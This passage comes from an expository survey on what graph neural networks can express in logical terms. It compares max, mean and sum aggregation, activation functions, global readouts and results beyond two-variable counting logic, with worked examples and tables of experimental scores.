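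The original construction still captures a GML formula whose largest threshold is k if max-k-sum replaces the sum. For "at least two blue neighbours", nodes with one, two and three blue neighbours have max-2-sums of 1, 2 and 2, which σ(sum − 1) maps to 0, 1 and 1.

For the converse, Cuenca Grau and colleagues use Otto's game from the previous section, with sets of at most k neighbours. Take the first layer in which a k-bounded network gives two nodes u and u′ different vectors. Then some vector h occurs fewer than k times among the neighbours of one node, say u′, and more often among those of u. The first player picks k neighbours of u with the vector h, or all of them if there are fewer than k. Any equally large set of neighbours of u′ contains a node with a different vector. The first player chooses this node, and the second player has to answer with a node that has the vector h. The new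 pair had different vectors one layer earlier, so the first player can repeat this until the colours differ.

If the second player can avoid losing for L rounds, an L-layer network therefore gives the same output at both nodes. By Otto's analysis of the game, the network is equivalent to a GML formula with quantifier depth at most L and thresholds at most k. Cuenca Grau and colleagues also correct an error in Otto's formulas for node types, which lacked a clause excluding neighbours of unlisted types. Without that clause, the formula for a red node with a single blue neighbour requires only that the node be red and have exactly one blue neighbour, so it also holds at a red node with one blue and one red neighbour.

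The results for k-bounded aggregation do not need to assume that the classifier is definable in FO. An AC-GNN with arbitrary aggregation can produce a different vector for every number of neighbours, and a finite formula cannot list infinitely many cases. With k-bounded aggregation, the network can produce only finitely many vectors, so an FO formula can express every classifier it computes. For example, such a network cannot detect whether a node has an even number of neighbours, because k and k + 1 identical neighbours give the same result.

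Cuenca Grau and colleagues prove six exact matches of this kind:

| What a layer aggregates over | Set-based aggregation | Bounded aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| neighbours | ML | GML |
| neighbours and, as a readout, all nodes | ML with "some node anywhere satisfies φ" | GML with global counting |
| neighbours and, separately, non-neighbours | FO² | C2 |

FO² is first-order logic with two variables and without counting quantifiers. The design in the last row is new. The formula Far (from the first section), "x is red and some node not adjacent to x is a hub", shows how it works. One layer marks the hubs, the nodes with at least two red neighbours. The next aggregates the marks of each node's non-neighbours and adds the node's own mark, because x itself counts as a node not adjacent to x. On the chain a–b–c–d–e, where b is the only hub, the result is 1 at b, d and e and 0 at a and c. Of b,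 d and e, only d is red, so the network labels d as true and the other nodes as false.

The separate aggregation is necessary because subtracting capped counts can give the wrong result. With exact sums, the number of hubs not adjacent to x is the total number of hubs minus the number adjacent to x. If both counts stop at 2, a node with two adjacent hubs gets 2 − 2 = 0 whether the graph has two hubs or five. In *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (2026), Funk and Kojelis show that limiting only the aggregation over neighbours has a similar effect, since even with an unrestricted readout, the FO classifiers that such networks capture are exactly those definable in GML with global counting.

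### Mean: fractions of neighbours

Mean aggregation is common in practice. GraphSAGE, an influential GNN design, and PinSAGE, Pinterest's recommender system, use it, and PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, often uses it by default. A mean is also easy to estimate from a random sample, which helps when nodes have very many neighbours.

Schönherr and Lutz describe mean networks by *ratio modal logic* (RML). It replaces "at least N neighbours satisfy φ" with two operators, "at least a fraction r of the neighbours satisfy φ" and "more than a fraction r of the neighbours satisfy φ", for r between 0 and 1. At a node without neighbours, the first is true and the second false. RML contains ML, because "some neighbour satisfies φ" means "more than a fraction 0 of the neighbours satisfy φ". On the chain a–b–c–d–e, "more than half of the neighbours are blue" is true only at a, whose single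 neighbour is blue. At c and d, exactly half of the neighbours are blue.

In the non-uniform setting, where each graph size may have its own network and its own formula, max networks express exactly the same classifiers as ML, mean networks the same as RML, and sum networks the same as GML. In this setting, RML is strictly stronger than ML and strictly weaker than GML. GML can express fractions because the graph size limits the number of neighbours, so a formula can list all cases.

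On graphs with six nodes, a network can capture "more than half of the neighbours are blue" by setting the new entry to σ(10 × mean − 5). No node has more than five neighbours, so the smallest possible fraction above 1/2 is 3/5. The entry is 0 at 1/2 or less and 1 at 3/5 or more. A node with four blue neighbours out of seven would get about 0.71, so larger graphs need a larger factor. Two different fractions with denominators up to n differ by at least 1/n², which gives a sufficient factor for each graph size.

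For the uniform setting, Schönherr and Lutz consider only classifiers definable in MSO, the extension of FO from the previous section. MSO cannot express the fractions of RML, and the properties definable in both RML and MSO are exactly those definable in ML. Among the MSO-definable classifiers, mean networks express exactly those definable in ML.

One half of the proof starts from the theorem on AC-GNNs, by which any such classifier is equivalent to a GML formula. To rule out counting, Schönherr and Lutz replace every node of a graph with c copies and connect every copy of one node to every copy of another if the original nodes were adjacent. Each kind of neighbour keeps the same share of the total, so a mean network gives each copy the same vector as the original. For example, if a red node has one blue neighbour, each of its copies has two when c = 2. The formula "at least two blue neighbours"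 changes from false to true while the network's output stays the same, so no mean network captures this formula.

The same argument works for any GML formula that is not equivalent to an ML formula. Let c be its largest threshold. For every depth, the formula is true at one node and false at another that satisfies the same ML formulas up to that depth. If we replace each node with c copies, every kind of neighbour that occurs does so at least c times, so the two nodes also satisfy the same GML formulas up to that depth with thresholds up to c. But the network's outputs for them still differ.

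#### Why continuity matters

In the other direction, a mean network has to capture "some neighbour is blue". If one of m neighbours is blue, the mean is 1/m, which approaches 0 as m grows. A continuous combination function therefore cannot map every positive mean to 1 and a mean of 0 to 0. Schönherr and Lutz use a step function, which jumps from 0 to 1, to let mean networks capture all of RML. But gradient descent, the usual training method, needs functions without such jumps.

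A continuous network can still capture "some neighbour is blue" by returning the mean and letting the classification function test whether it is greater than 0. For "no neighbour is blue", it can return the mean multiplied by −1 and test whether the result is at least 0. It cannot capture a formula that combines both kinds of condition, such as "some neighbour is blue and no neighbour is green".

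Suppose that a network with continuous combination functions captures this formula by testing whether a fixed entry of a node's final vector is greater than a number t. Take a red node x with N blue neighbours that have no other edges. The formula is true at x, and the entry has the same value above t for every N, because the mean does not depend on N. Now add one green neighbour. As N grows, this changes the mean less and less, and by continuity the change in every later layer shrinks too. For large enough N, the entry therefore stays above t, although the formula is now false.

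If the test is "at least t" instead, the argument starts with N red neighbours, where the formula is false and the entry is below t. Adding one blue neighbour makes the formula true, but for large N the entry stays below t.

Schönherr and Lutz prove that, among the classifiers definable in MSO, mean networks with continuous combination functions and a threshold test express exactly those definable in *alternation-free modal logic* (AFML). This logic does not mix "some neighbour" with "all neighbours". Its formulas form two families, both of which allow colours, negated colours, "and" and "or". One family adds "some neighbour satisfies φ" and "there are no neighbours", and the other adds "all neighbours satisfy φ" and "there is at least one neighbour". The result holds for simple layers with ReLU, truncated ReLU or the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

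With ReLU, the construction represents "false" by 0 and "true" by any number in (0, 1]. The earlier rule for "and", σ(p + q − 1), then fails because it gives 0 when two true subformulas both have the value 1/3. Using min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q) instead would be correct.

Continuous mean networks still capture all of ML if the classification function is arbitrary, so continuity alone does not reduce their power to AFML. The construction represents "true" by irrational and "false" by rational numbers, which the classification function must distinguish. Schönherr and Lutz regard AFML as the more realistic description of mean networks in practice. For sum and max networks, requiring continuity and a threshold test does not change the expressive power.

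| Aggregation | Graphs of a fixed size | All graphs, classifiers in MSO | All graphs, all classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | ML | ML | ML |
| mean | RML | ML | more than ML |
| mean, continuous with threshold | RML | AFML | more than AFML |
| sum | GML | GML | more than GML |

The last column has no exact logic for mean networks. RML does not match the continuous ones, because each can express properties that the other cannot. Continuous mean networks can test whether more neighbours are blue than red by subtracting two means, and RML cannot express this test. But they cannot capture the RML formula "more than half of the neighbours have more than half of their neighbours blue".

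### Counting with linear inequalities

A sum network can test in one layer whether a node has more blue than red neighbours by computing σ(number of blue neighbours − number of red neighbours), which is 1 if there are more blue ones and 0 otherwise. FO cannot define this classifier. If it could, then by the theorem on AC-GNNs, some GML formula with thresholds up to some N would also define it. Take a red node with N + 1 blue and N red neighbours and another with N blue and N + 1 red ones, where the neighbours have no other edges. Both have at least N neighbours of each colour, so the formula has the same value at both, but only the first has more blue neighbours.

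Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues (2024), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks*, define a logic for such comparisons, called K#. Besides colours, "not" and "or", it has linear inequalities with whole-number coefficients. Their terms are constants, #φ, which is the number of neighbours that satisfy φ, and 1_φ, which is 1 if φ is true at the node itself and 0 otherwise. GML is part of K#, because "at least N neighbours satisfy φ" is the inequality #φ ≥ N. Nunn and colleagues give the example of a network that recommends people in a social network if they have a musician among their friends and at most a third of their friends play the tuba:

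#musician ≥ 1 and #true ≥ 3 × #tubaplayer

Here #true is the number of all friends.

A network can evaluate an inequality of the form s ≥ 0, where s is always a whole number, by computing σ(s + 1). This gives the correct truth value because s + 1 is at least 1 when the inequality is true and at most 0 when it is false. For example, 8 ≤ 3 × #Blue becomes σ(3 × (number of blue neighbours) − 7), which is σ(−1) = 0 for two blue neighbours and σ(2) = 1 for three.

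The inequality can be part of a larger formula, such as "not (Red(x) or 8 ≤ 3 × #Blue)". The network keeps five entries for Red, Blue, the inequality, the "or" and the whole formula. The entry for "or" is σ(entry for Red + entry for the inequality), and the last is σ(1 − entry for "or"). At a blue node with three blue neighbours, it computes

| | Red | Blue | Inequality | "or" | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
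| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nunn and colleagues use two layers for their version of this example, but the table shows that it takes three, because the formula is false at this node.

The opposite translation works for sum networks with whole-number parameters, truncated ReLU and a linear inequality as the final test. All their entries are 0 or 1 in every layer, because σ turns any whole number into one of the two. Each entry is therefore the truth value of a K# formula. For example, if a layer computes σ(own red entry + 2 × own blue entry − 3 × red neighbours + 4 × blue neighbours + 5), the formula is

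1_Red + 2 × 1_Blue − 3 × #Red + 4 × #Blue + 5 ≥ 1

The formulas for the next layer use these formulas in place of the colours. The translation takes polynomial time if the formula can refer to an earlier part instead of copying it. K# matches these networks exactly, without any restriction to FO.

K# still cannot express "an even number of neighbours". If a red node has n neighbours, all blue and with no other edges, then they all satisfy the same formulas. So #φ is 0 or n, and any inequality at the red node compares a multiple of n with a constant. As n grows, each inequality eventually stays true or stays false, and so does every formula built from them, but the parity of n keeps changing. The networks of Nunn and colleagues therefore cannot compute this property either. A network can compute it with a combination function that keeps oscillating, such as (1 + cos πz)/2, which is 1 at even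 and 0 at odd whole numbers.

*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (2024) contains a similar logic whose inequalities may have fractional coefficients. The paper calls these inequalities Presburger quantifiers, after the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

### Activation functions

The non-linear function in a simple layer is its activation function. *A Logical View of GNN-Style Computation and the Role of Activation Functions* (Barceló, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) compares activation functions for sum networks, considering both the number a network returns and the classifier obtained by treating positive numbers as true.

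Without an activation function, the output is a linear combination of walk counts, namely the number of walks of each length that start at x and the number of those that end at a node of each colour. The network can therefore express "more red than blue neighbours", which is not in FO, but not "some red neighbour and some blue neighbour", which is in ML. Suppose x has exactly two neighbours, neither of which has other edges. Because the output is linear in the colours, its value for one red and one blue neighbour is the average of its values for two red and for two blue neighbours. If the average is positive, at least one of the other two values is too, so the network wrongly accepts a node whose neighbours are all one colour.

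Such a network also has no information about the colours in the middle of a walk. In a chain v₀–v₁–v₂–v₃–v₄, the number of walks of any given length from v₁ to v₂ equals the total number from v₁ to v₀ and v₄. For example, there are three walks of length 3 to v₂, two to v₀ and one to v₄. The output at v₁ is therefore the same whether only v₂ is blue or only v₀ and v₄ are. But v₁ has a blue neighbour with two red neighbours only in the first case.

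Truncated ReLU, the step function and the sign function are *eventually constant*, meaning that each has one fixed value for all sufficiently small inputs and another for all sufficiently large ones. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues prove that all such functions give the same expressive power if the parameters are rational and the network may also have linear layers, which apply no activation function. Every number that such a network computes is a multiple of some fixed fraction 1/d. The activation function therefore receives only finitely many inputs between its two constant parts, and a combination of step functions can reproduce its values there. So adding the sign function to a network with truncated ReLU and linear layers does not make it more expressive.

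Linear layers add expressive power. For example, they let a network check whether as many two-step walks from x end at a green node as at a blue node. Two linear layers count these walks exactly, and a final layer compares the counts. Without linear layers, networks with eventually constant activation functions cannot express this classifier. They have the same expressive power as the logic with Presburger quantifiers, which can count the neighbours that satisfy an inequality but cannot add up the neighbours' own counts.

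ReLU has no upper limit, which makes it more expressive still. One ReLU layer can return the number of red neighbours minus the number of blue ones, or 0 if this is negative. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues prove that no network with linear layers and eventually constant activation functions returns this number on all graphs. Such a network can determine whether there are more red neighbours than blue ones, and it can compute the difference, but it cannot multiply the two results.

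Their proof must rule out useful information from other nodes, so it uses a symmetric tree. Some white nodes have r red and b blue neighbours, and others have b red and r blue ones. Away from the edge of the tree, every red or blue node has two neighbours, one white node of each kind. Swapping r and b therefore leaves the sum of its neighbours' values unchanged, so the sum does not show which colour is more common among the root's neighbours. This separation concerns the numbers that the networks return.

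*Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* proves that sum networks with the smooth activation functions sigmoid or tanh cannot express all GML formulas. Many such networks can do so if the number of parameters may grow logarithmically with the largest number of neighbours in the graph. For one activation function, growth with the logarithm of the logarithm is enough. Schönherr and Lutz show that, for a fixed graph size, sum networks can express all of GML, and mean networks all of RML, with any continuous non-polynomial activation function. They leave open whether the same is true of max networks and ML.

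### Networks whose answers survive changes to the graph

One can restrict a network by requiring that certain changes to the graph never turn its answer from true to false, instead of by fixing its functions. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau do this for three kinds of change, in a setting where nodes may have several labels or none. If adding nodes, edges and labels never turns a true answer false, as described in the previous section, the network is equivalent to a GML formula without "not". The other two results concern a weaker and a stronger condition.

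| Changes that keep a true answer true | Matching logic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| new nodes, with any edges to old ones | GML with "not" only directly before labels | at least two neighbours that are not red |
| also new edges and labels on old nodes | GML without "not" | at least two blue neighbours |
| also merging nodes | ML without "not" | some blue neighbour |

The example in the first row becomes false if one of exactly two such neighbours gains the label red. The example in the second row can become false if two blue neighbours merge into one. "All neighbours are blue" is not in any of the three logics, since adding one red neighbour makes it false.

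Wałęga and Cuenca Grau also find network designs that match each row. GML without "not" corresponds to monotonic networks, whose aggregation and combination functions never decrease when an input increases or a neighbour is added. Monotonic networks with max aggregation correspond to ML without "not". Adding one layer before a monotonic network is enough to match the first row. This layer transforms each node's labels without using its neighbours, and can add an entry for "not red", which the monotonic layers process like any other label. Mean aggregation is not monotonic, because a new red neighbour can lower the average of the blue entries.

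Some monotonic designs in use also require all weights to be non-negative. This loses no expressive power, since every monotonic network is equivalent to one with simple layers and non-negative weights. But no network from the table can capture "exactly two blue neighbours", because adding a third blue neighbour makes the property false.

The proofs rely on describing a network with finitely many minimal trees. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show that this is possible by proving that any infinite sequence of trees of limited height contains a tree that fits inside a later one, with root matched to root. The height limit is necessary. For each n ≥ 1, take a chain of n + 2 nodes rooted at the first, and attach one extra leaf to the first node and one to the second-to-last. This tree has two nodes at distance n + 1 from the root, while any taller tree in the family has only one. No tree in the family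 therefore fits inside a taller one, so the family has infinitely many minimal members. The limit holds for a network with L layers because its output depends only on trees of height at most L.

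## Adding a global readout: beyond two-variable counting logic

GML is the limit for AC-GNNs because they receive information only along edges. A quantifier without a guard ranges over nodes that may lie anywhere in the graph, and Barceló and colleagues use this C2 formula as their example:

Red(x) and ∃y ( not E(x,y) and ∃≥2 x ( E(y,x) and Blue(x) ) )

The formula is true at a red node x if some node y not adjacent to x has at least two blue neighbours. Since y may be far from x or in a separate part of the graph, no AC-GNN captures the formula.

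An ACR-GNN can check whether x is red and some node not adjacent to x has at least two blue neighbours. The first layer marks every node with at least two blue neighbours. The second layer uses a readout to count all marked nodes, then subtracts the number of marked neighbours of x, which leaves the number of marked nodes not adjacent to x. The last layer checks that this number is at least 1 and that x is red.

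For example, take two blue nodes p and q and three red nodes u, v and w, with the edges u–p, u–q, u–v and w–p. Only u is a blue hub.

| Node | Colour | Blue hubs in the graph | Blue hubs among the neighbours | Difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| q | blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| u | red | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| v | red | 1 | 1 | 0 | false |
| w | red | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |

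The formula is true at u because u counts as a node not adjacent to itself.

### Eight modalities

Barceló and colleagues prove that simple homogeneous ACR-GNNs capture every C2 classifier. Their proof first translates the C2 formula into a modal logic that Carsten Lutz, Ulrike Sattler and Frank Wolter introduced in 2001, extended with counting. Its quantifiers have the form ⟨S⟩≥N φ, "at least N nodes in S satisfy φ". The modality S is an expression that picks out a set of nodes as seen from x. It starts from e, the neighbours of x, and id, the node x itself, and combines them with union (∪), intersection (∩) and complement (¬). The formula above becomes

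Red and ⟨¬e⟩≥1 ⟨e⟩≥2 Blue

There are infinitely many such expressions, but they define only eight different sets. A node x divides the graph into three parts: x itself, its neighbours and all remaining nodes. Union, intersection and complement never split these parts, so every modality selects some combination of them, and there are 2³ = 8 combinations.

For each one, the network can compute how many nodes satisfy φ from three numbers it already has: the node's own entry for φ (h), the sum of its neighbours' entries (a), and the readout over all nodes (r).

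| Modality | Nodes it picks out | Number that satisfy φ |
|---|---|---|
| id | x | h |
| e | the neighbours of x | a |
| id ∪ e | x and its neighbours | h + a |
| ¬id ∩ ¬e | all nodes except x and its neighbours | r − h − a |
| ¬id | all nodes except x | r − h |
| ¬e | all nodes except the neighbours of x | r − a |
| e ∪ ¬e | all nodes | r |
| e ∩ ¬e | none | 0 |

The new entry for ⟨S⟩≥N φ is σ(number + 1 − N), as in the GML construction. The rules for colours, "not" and "and" stay the same, and only the four rows that contain r need a readout.

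It remains to translate C2 into this logic. Lutz, Sattler and Wolter did this for two variables without counting, and Barceló and colleagues state that the proof extends to counting quantifiers. A normal form in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* helps to show why. On undirected graphs, any C2 formula about x and y is equivalent to an "or" of finitely many cases. Each case consists of a condition on x alone, a condition on y alone, and one of three relations between them: adjacent, equal, or different and not adjacent. A counting quantifier over y can therefore divide its threshold among the three parts of the graph. For example, "at least two nodes other than x are either blue and adjacent to x or red and not adjacent to x" becomes

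⟨e⟩≥2 Blue or ⟨¬id ∩ ¬e⟩≥2 Red or ( ⟨e⟩≥1 Blue and ⟨¬id ∩ ¬e⟩≥1 Red )

There are only finitely many ways to divide a threshold, so the result is always a finite formula.

### One readout at the end

This construction may use a readout in every layer, but Barceló and colleagues show that a single readout in the last layer is enough to capture any C2 formula if the network may use arbitrary functions. The local layers give each node a complete description of its surroundings. The readout then collects the descriptions of all nodes, and the last combination function evaluates the whole formula at once.

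The description is a single whole number. A node with the number c whose neighbours have the numbers x₁, …, xₖ gets the new number

2ᶜ × p(x₁) × … × p(xₖ)

where p(0) = 3, p(1) = 5, p(2) = 7 and so on through the odd primes. For example, a node with the number 1 and neighbours with the numbers 0, 0 and 1 gets 2 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 90. Since every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, 90 determines all four numbers. After t layers, a node's number therefore encodes its unravelling to depth t, the tree of all walks of up to t steps from the node.

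The last layer decodes the trees and works through the subformulas from the inside out. To evaluate ⟨¬e⟩≥N φ at a node of a tree, it counts the trees whose root satisfies φ, which gives the total for the graph, and subtracts the number of the node's children that satisfy φ. (Barceló and colleagues state this rule for ¬id ∩ ¬e, but there the node itself must also be left out if it satisfies φ.)

For a formula of quantifier depth L, the proof uses L − 1 local layers before the readout, which is one too few because the last layer does not aggregate over neighbours. For example, "x has a blue neighbour" has depth 1, so the network would never aggregate over neighbours. The argument works with L local layers.

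Using a single readout makes the numbers very large. If every node starts with the number 1 and has three neighbours, each node's number is 2 × 5³ = 250 after one layer. After two layers the number is 2²⁵⁰ × 1601³, which has 85 digits. Barceló and colleagues present this network as a theoretical construction and do not claim that anyone could build it.

### The experiments of 2020

A theorem that some network captures a formula does not imply that training will find its weights. Barceló and colleagues tested whether it does, using artificial graphs with five colours. They trained simple AC-GNNs and ACR-GNNs, as well as GIN, a sum-based AC-GNN design by Xu and colleagues. Each network was trained on 5,000 graphs, then tested on 500 new graphs of similar size and 500 larger ones. They measured the percentage of nodes that each network labelled correctly.

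The first formula was "Red(x) and some node is blue". The training graphs had 50 to 100 nodes and the larger test graphs 100 to 200. Half of the graphs had no blue node, and the others typically had fewer than five. Some graphs were lines with blue nodes in one half and red nodes in the other, so many red nodes were far from any blue one. The rest were random graphs.

| Network | Lines, training | Lines, larger test | Random, training | Random, larger test |
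|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-GNN, 7 layers | 89.2 | 89.7 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| GIN, 7 layers | 86.3 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| ACR-GNN, 1 layer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On average, 18 of the 75 nodes in a training graph satisfied the formula, so a network that always answers "false" would score 76%. The AC-GNN's 89.2% on lines is only about 13 points higher.

On random graphs with twice as many edges as nodes, the seven-layer AC-GNN scored 99.5 in training and on both test sets, although no AC-GNN captures the formula. Barceló and colleagues suggest that nodes in denser graphs are closer together, so seven layers can carry a blue node's colour to more of the red nodes. A network can therefore score highly on one kind of graph without being able to express the formula.

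The second experiment used nested formulas. Rule 1 is true at x if between 8 and 10 blue nodes are not adjacent to x. Rule 2 is true at x if between 10 and 20 nodes that satisfy rule 1 are not adjacent to x. Rule 3 is true at x if between 10 and 30 nodes that satisfy rule 2 are not adjacent to x. The random training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and 280 to 350 edges, and the larger test graphs had 51 to 60 nodes. The first row of the table gives the score for always answering "true" or always answering "false", whichever is better.

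| Network | Rule 1, training | Rule 1, larger test | Rule 2, training | Rule 2, larger test | Rule 3, training | Rule 3, larger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere | 53 | 51 | 63 | 60 | 57 | 77 |
| AC-GNN | 83.9 | 67.1 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 65.7 | 63.2 |
| 2 layers, final readout only | 100 | 100 | 86.3 | 69.4 | 78.8 | 77.0 |
| ACR-GNN, 1 layer | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.3 |
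| ACR-GNN, 3 layers | 100 | 100 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 81.7 | 74.8 |

All networks with a readout learned rule 1 perfectly on the training graphs. On the larger graphs, only a three-layer network with just a final readout made errors, scoring 82.5. For rule 2, more readouts helped, even though one is enough in theory. For rule 3, the result on the larger graphs is weaker than it seems. Barceló and colleagues compare the scores with a baseline of 50, but answering "false" for every node scores 77, because only 23% of the nodes in that test set satisfy the rule. None of the networks did noticeably better than 77.

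Expressiveness cannot explain the 81.7 of the three-layer ACR-GNN on its own training graphs, because there are weights that compute rule 3 without error. Each layer would count the non-adjacent nodes that satisfy the previous rule. It would then test whether this number z lies between N and M with

ReLU(z − N + 1) − ReLU(z − N) − ReLU(z − M) + ReLU(z − M − 1)

which is 1 for whole numbers from N to M and 0 for all others. Training did not find such weights. Barceló and colleagues varied only the number of layers and the choice of aggregation, combination and readout functions, so other training settings might have come closer.

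The experiments also included a real benchmark, in which the network predicts the functions of proteins from a graph of their interactions. The readout did not help there. The best AC-GNN reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.5 out of 100, and the best ACR-GNN reached 95.4. Every AC-GNN is an ACR-GNN whose readout has weight 0, so ACR-GNNs can express everything AC-GNNs can. Their lower score must come from training or from how well the trained network generalized to new graphs. The benchmark may also not require information about the whole graph.

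### A rule beyond C2

Barceló and colleagues left open whether the FO classifiers that ACR-GNNs capture are exactly those of C2. After five years, *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2* (Hauke and Wałęga, 2026) showed that they are not. This is the published version of the paper with the normal form.

Their example is easiest to see on directed graphs, where E(x,y) means that an edge leads from x to y, and the network aggregates separately over incoming and outgoing edges. The classifier is true at every node if the edges form a strict linear order, and false at every node otherwise. In a strict linear order, the nodes can be put in a row so that each node has an edge to every later node and to no other. FO defines this with three conditions:

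- No node has an edge to itself.
- Any two different nodes have an edge between them in at least one direction.
- If E(x,y) and E(y,z), then E(x,z).

The last condition, transitivity, involves three nodes at once, and an ACR-GNN cannot check it directly. But Hauke and Wałęga show that it can be replaced by the condition that no two nodes have the same number of outgoing edges. In a graph with n nodes and no edges from a node to itself, these numbers must be 0, 1, …, n − 1. Every other node must have an edge to the node with no outgoing edges, because any two nodes have an edge between them. The node with one outgoing edge therefore has no edge to any of the remaining nodes, so they must all have edges to it, and so on up the order.

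Their network uses incoming edges instead and has three layers. If n is now the number of edges that lead into a node, the first layer gives the node the number 10ⁿ. The second keeps this number and adds up the numbers of the nodes that have edges to it. On the order a, b, c, d the result is

| Node | Incoming edges | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| b | 1 | 10 | (10, 1) |
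| c | 2 | 100 | (100, 11) |
| d | 3 | 1000 | (1000, 111) |

The readout in the third layer checks that all first entries are different and that every second entry is a row of n ones. If both are true, each node's incoming edges come from exactly the nodes with fewer incoming edges, so the graph is a strict linear order.

Both checks are needed. In a directed cycle of three nodes, every node has the first entry 10. In the graph with the edges a→c, b→c and c→b, the first entries of a, b and c are 1, 10 and 100, but b's second entry is 100 instead of 1.

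### Why C2 cannot define the order

To prove that no C2 formula defines strict linear orders, Hauke and Wałęga use a version of the WL test that records any count above a limit c as c. In each round, a node v gets a new label that records its old label and how often each label occurs in four groups of other nodes. The groups are the nodes that have only an edge to v, only an edge from v, both, or neither.

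Two nodes, even in different graphs, have the same label after ℓ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas with quantifier depth at most ℓ and thresholds at most c. Since each C2 formula has some depth and some largest threshold, it is enough to find, for every ℓ and c, a strict linear order and another graph that the test cannot separate.

Let n = ℓc + 1 and take the order v₋ₙ, …, v₀, …, vₙ. The other graph is the same except that the edge from v₋₁ to v₁ points the other way. This creates the cycle v₋₁→v₀→v₁→v₋₁, so the other graph is not an order.

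For ℓ = c = 2, each graph has eleven nodes. After the first round, the seven nodes from v₋₃ to v₃ share a label in both graphs, since each has at least two incoming and two outgoing edges. In the second round, the reversed edge could affect only its endpoints, v₋₁ and v₁, which both have this label. Not counting that edge in either direction, each endpoint has at least two incoming and two outgoing edges connecting it to other nodes with the same label.

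The test has therefore already reached its limit of two in each direction and gives v₋₁ and v₁ the same labels in both graphs. The same construction works for larger ℓ and c with more nodes. A network with exact sums detects the change, because v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ now all have five incoming edges.

The original question concerned undirected graphs, so Hauke and Wałęga encode the direction of an edge with colours. They replace each edge u→w with a path u–s–t–w, with one colour for the original nodes, another for s and a third for t. The order a, b, c, d becomes an undirected graph with 16 nodes and 18 edges. A five-layer ACR-GNN recognises encoded orders. FO can also define them, but C2 cannot, because the test with limited counting does not separate the encoded versions of the two graphs either.

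The example also shows that infinitary C2 defines FO properties that ordinary C2 does not. With infinitely long "and"s, C2 can require, for every whole number i at once, that no two different nodes have exactly i outgoing edges, which lets it define strict linear orders. A similar extension of GML defines no new FO properties, as long as the quantifier depth stays bounded.

### Plain sums are enough

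Hauke and Wałęga's network uses powers of ten and a readout that compares all pairs of nodes. Ordinary networks do not contain such functions, so it was still possible that simple ACR-GNNs stay within C2. Funk and Kojelis ruled this out with a different test for strict linear orders. A directed graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has

- n(n − 1)/2 edges, and
- n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths.

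A two-step path is an edge u→v followed by an edge v→w, where u and w may be the same node. The two numbers are the binomial coefficients C(n,2) and C(n,3), the numbers of pairs and triples of nodes.

For n = 4, the test requires 6 edges and 4 two-step paths. In the order a, b, c, d, the nodes have 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 outgoing edges. The number of two-step paths through a node is its number of incoming edges times its number of outgoing edges, so the total is 0 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 4. For n = 3, the test requires 3 edges and 1 two-step path. It needs both counts because a directed cycle of three nodes has 3 edges but 3 two-step paths, while the graph a→b→c has 1 two-step path but only 2 edges.

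If every pair of nodes has exactly one edge between them, any three nodes form either a linear order, which contains one two-step path, or a cycle, which contains three. The total number of two-step paths is therefore C(n,3) plus twice the number of three-node cycles, so it equals C(n,3) only if there are no such cycles. The edges are then transitive, because if u→v and v→w, an edge from w to u would complete a cycle, so the edge between u and w must go from u to w.

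Funk and Kojelis had to cover graphs with missing edges, edges in both directions and self-loops. For a fixed number of edges, the number of two-step paths is smallest when the nodes with the most outgoing edges have the fewest incoming ones. The numbers of outgoing edges limit how closely a graph can match this pattern, which gives a lower bound on the number of two-step paths. If these numbers are not n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, moving an outgoing edge from a node with too many to a node with too few lowers the bound. The minimum, C(n,3), is therefore possible only for this sequence. The numbers of incoming edges must then be 0, 1, …, n − 1, and only a strict linear order has these numbers.

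A simple ACR-GNN with six layers and the ordinary ReLU can carry out the test:

| Layer | What each node computes | Values for the order a, b, c, d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the number 1 | 1 |
| 2 | its number of outgoing edges; n | 3, 2, 1, 0; 4 |
| 3 | the number of edges in the graph; the two-step paths that start at the node; n²; C(n,2) | 6; 3, 1, 0, 0; 16; 6 |
| 4 | the number of two-step paths in the graph; C(n,3) | 4; 4 |
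| 5 | ReLU of each difference, in both directions | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 6 | the sum of these four numbers | 0 |

The network accepts if the last number is 0. For the directed cycle of three nodes, this number is 3 − 1 = 2. Layer 4 computes C(n,3) as (n³ − 3n² + 2n)/6, where each power of n requires one more readout.

This theorem also assumes exact numbers. The common 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number only up to 2²⁴ = 256³, so rounding can make the comparison wrong on graphs with more than 256 nodes.

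For undirected graphs, Funk and Kojelis need a different encoding, because Hauke and Wałęga's allows several encoded edges between the same two nodes, which would distort the counts. They split each node v into a source and a sink, joined through a third node, and replace each edge v→u with an edge between the source of v and the sink of u. This adds exactly 2n edges. The two-step paths correspond one to one to longer paths in the new graph, so the network can carry out the same test.

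### Where an exact match returns

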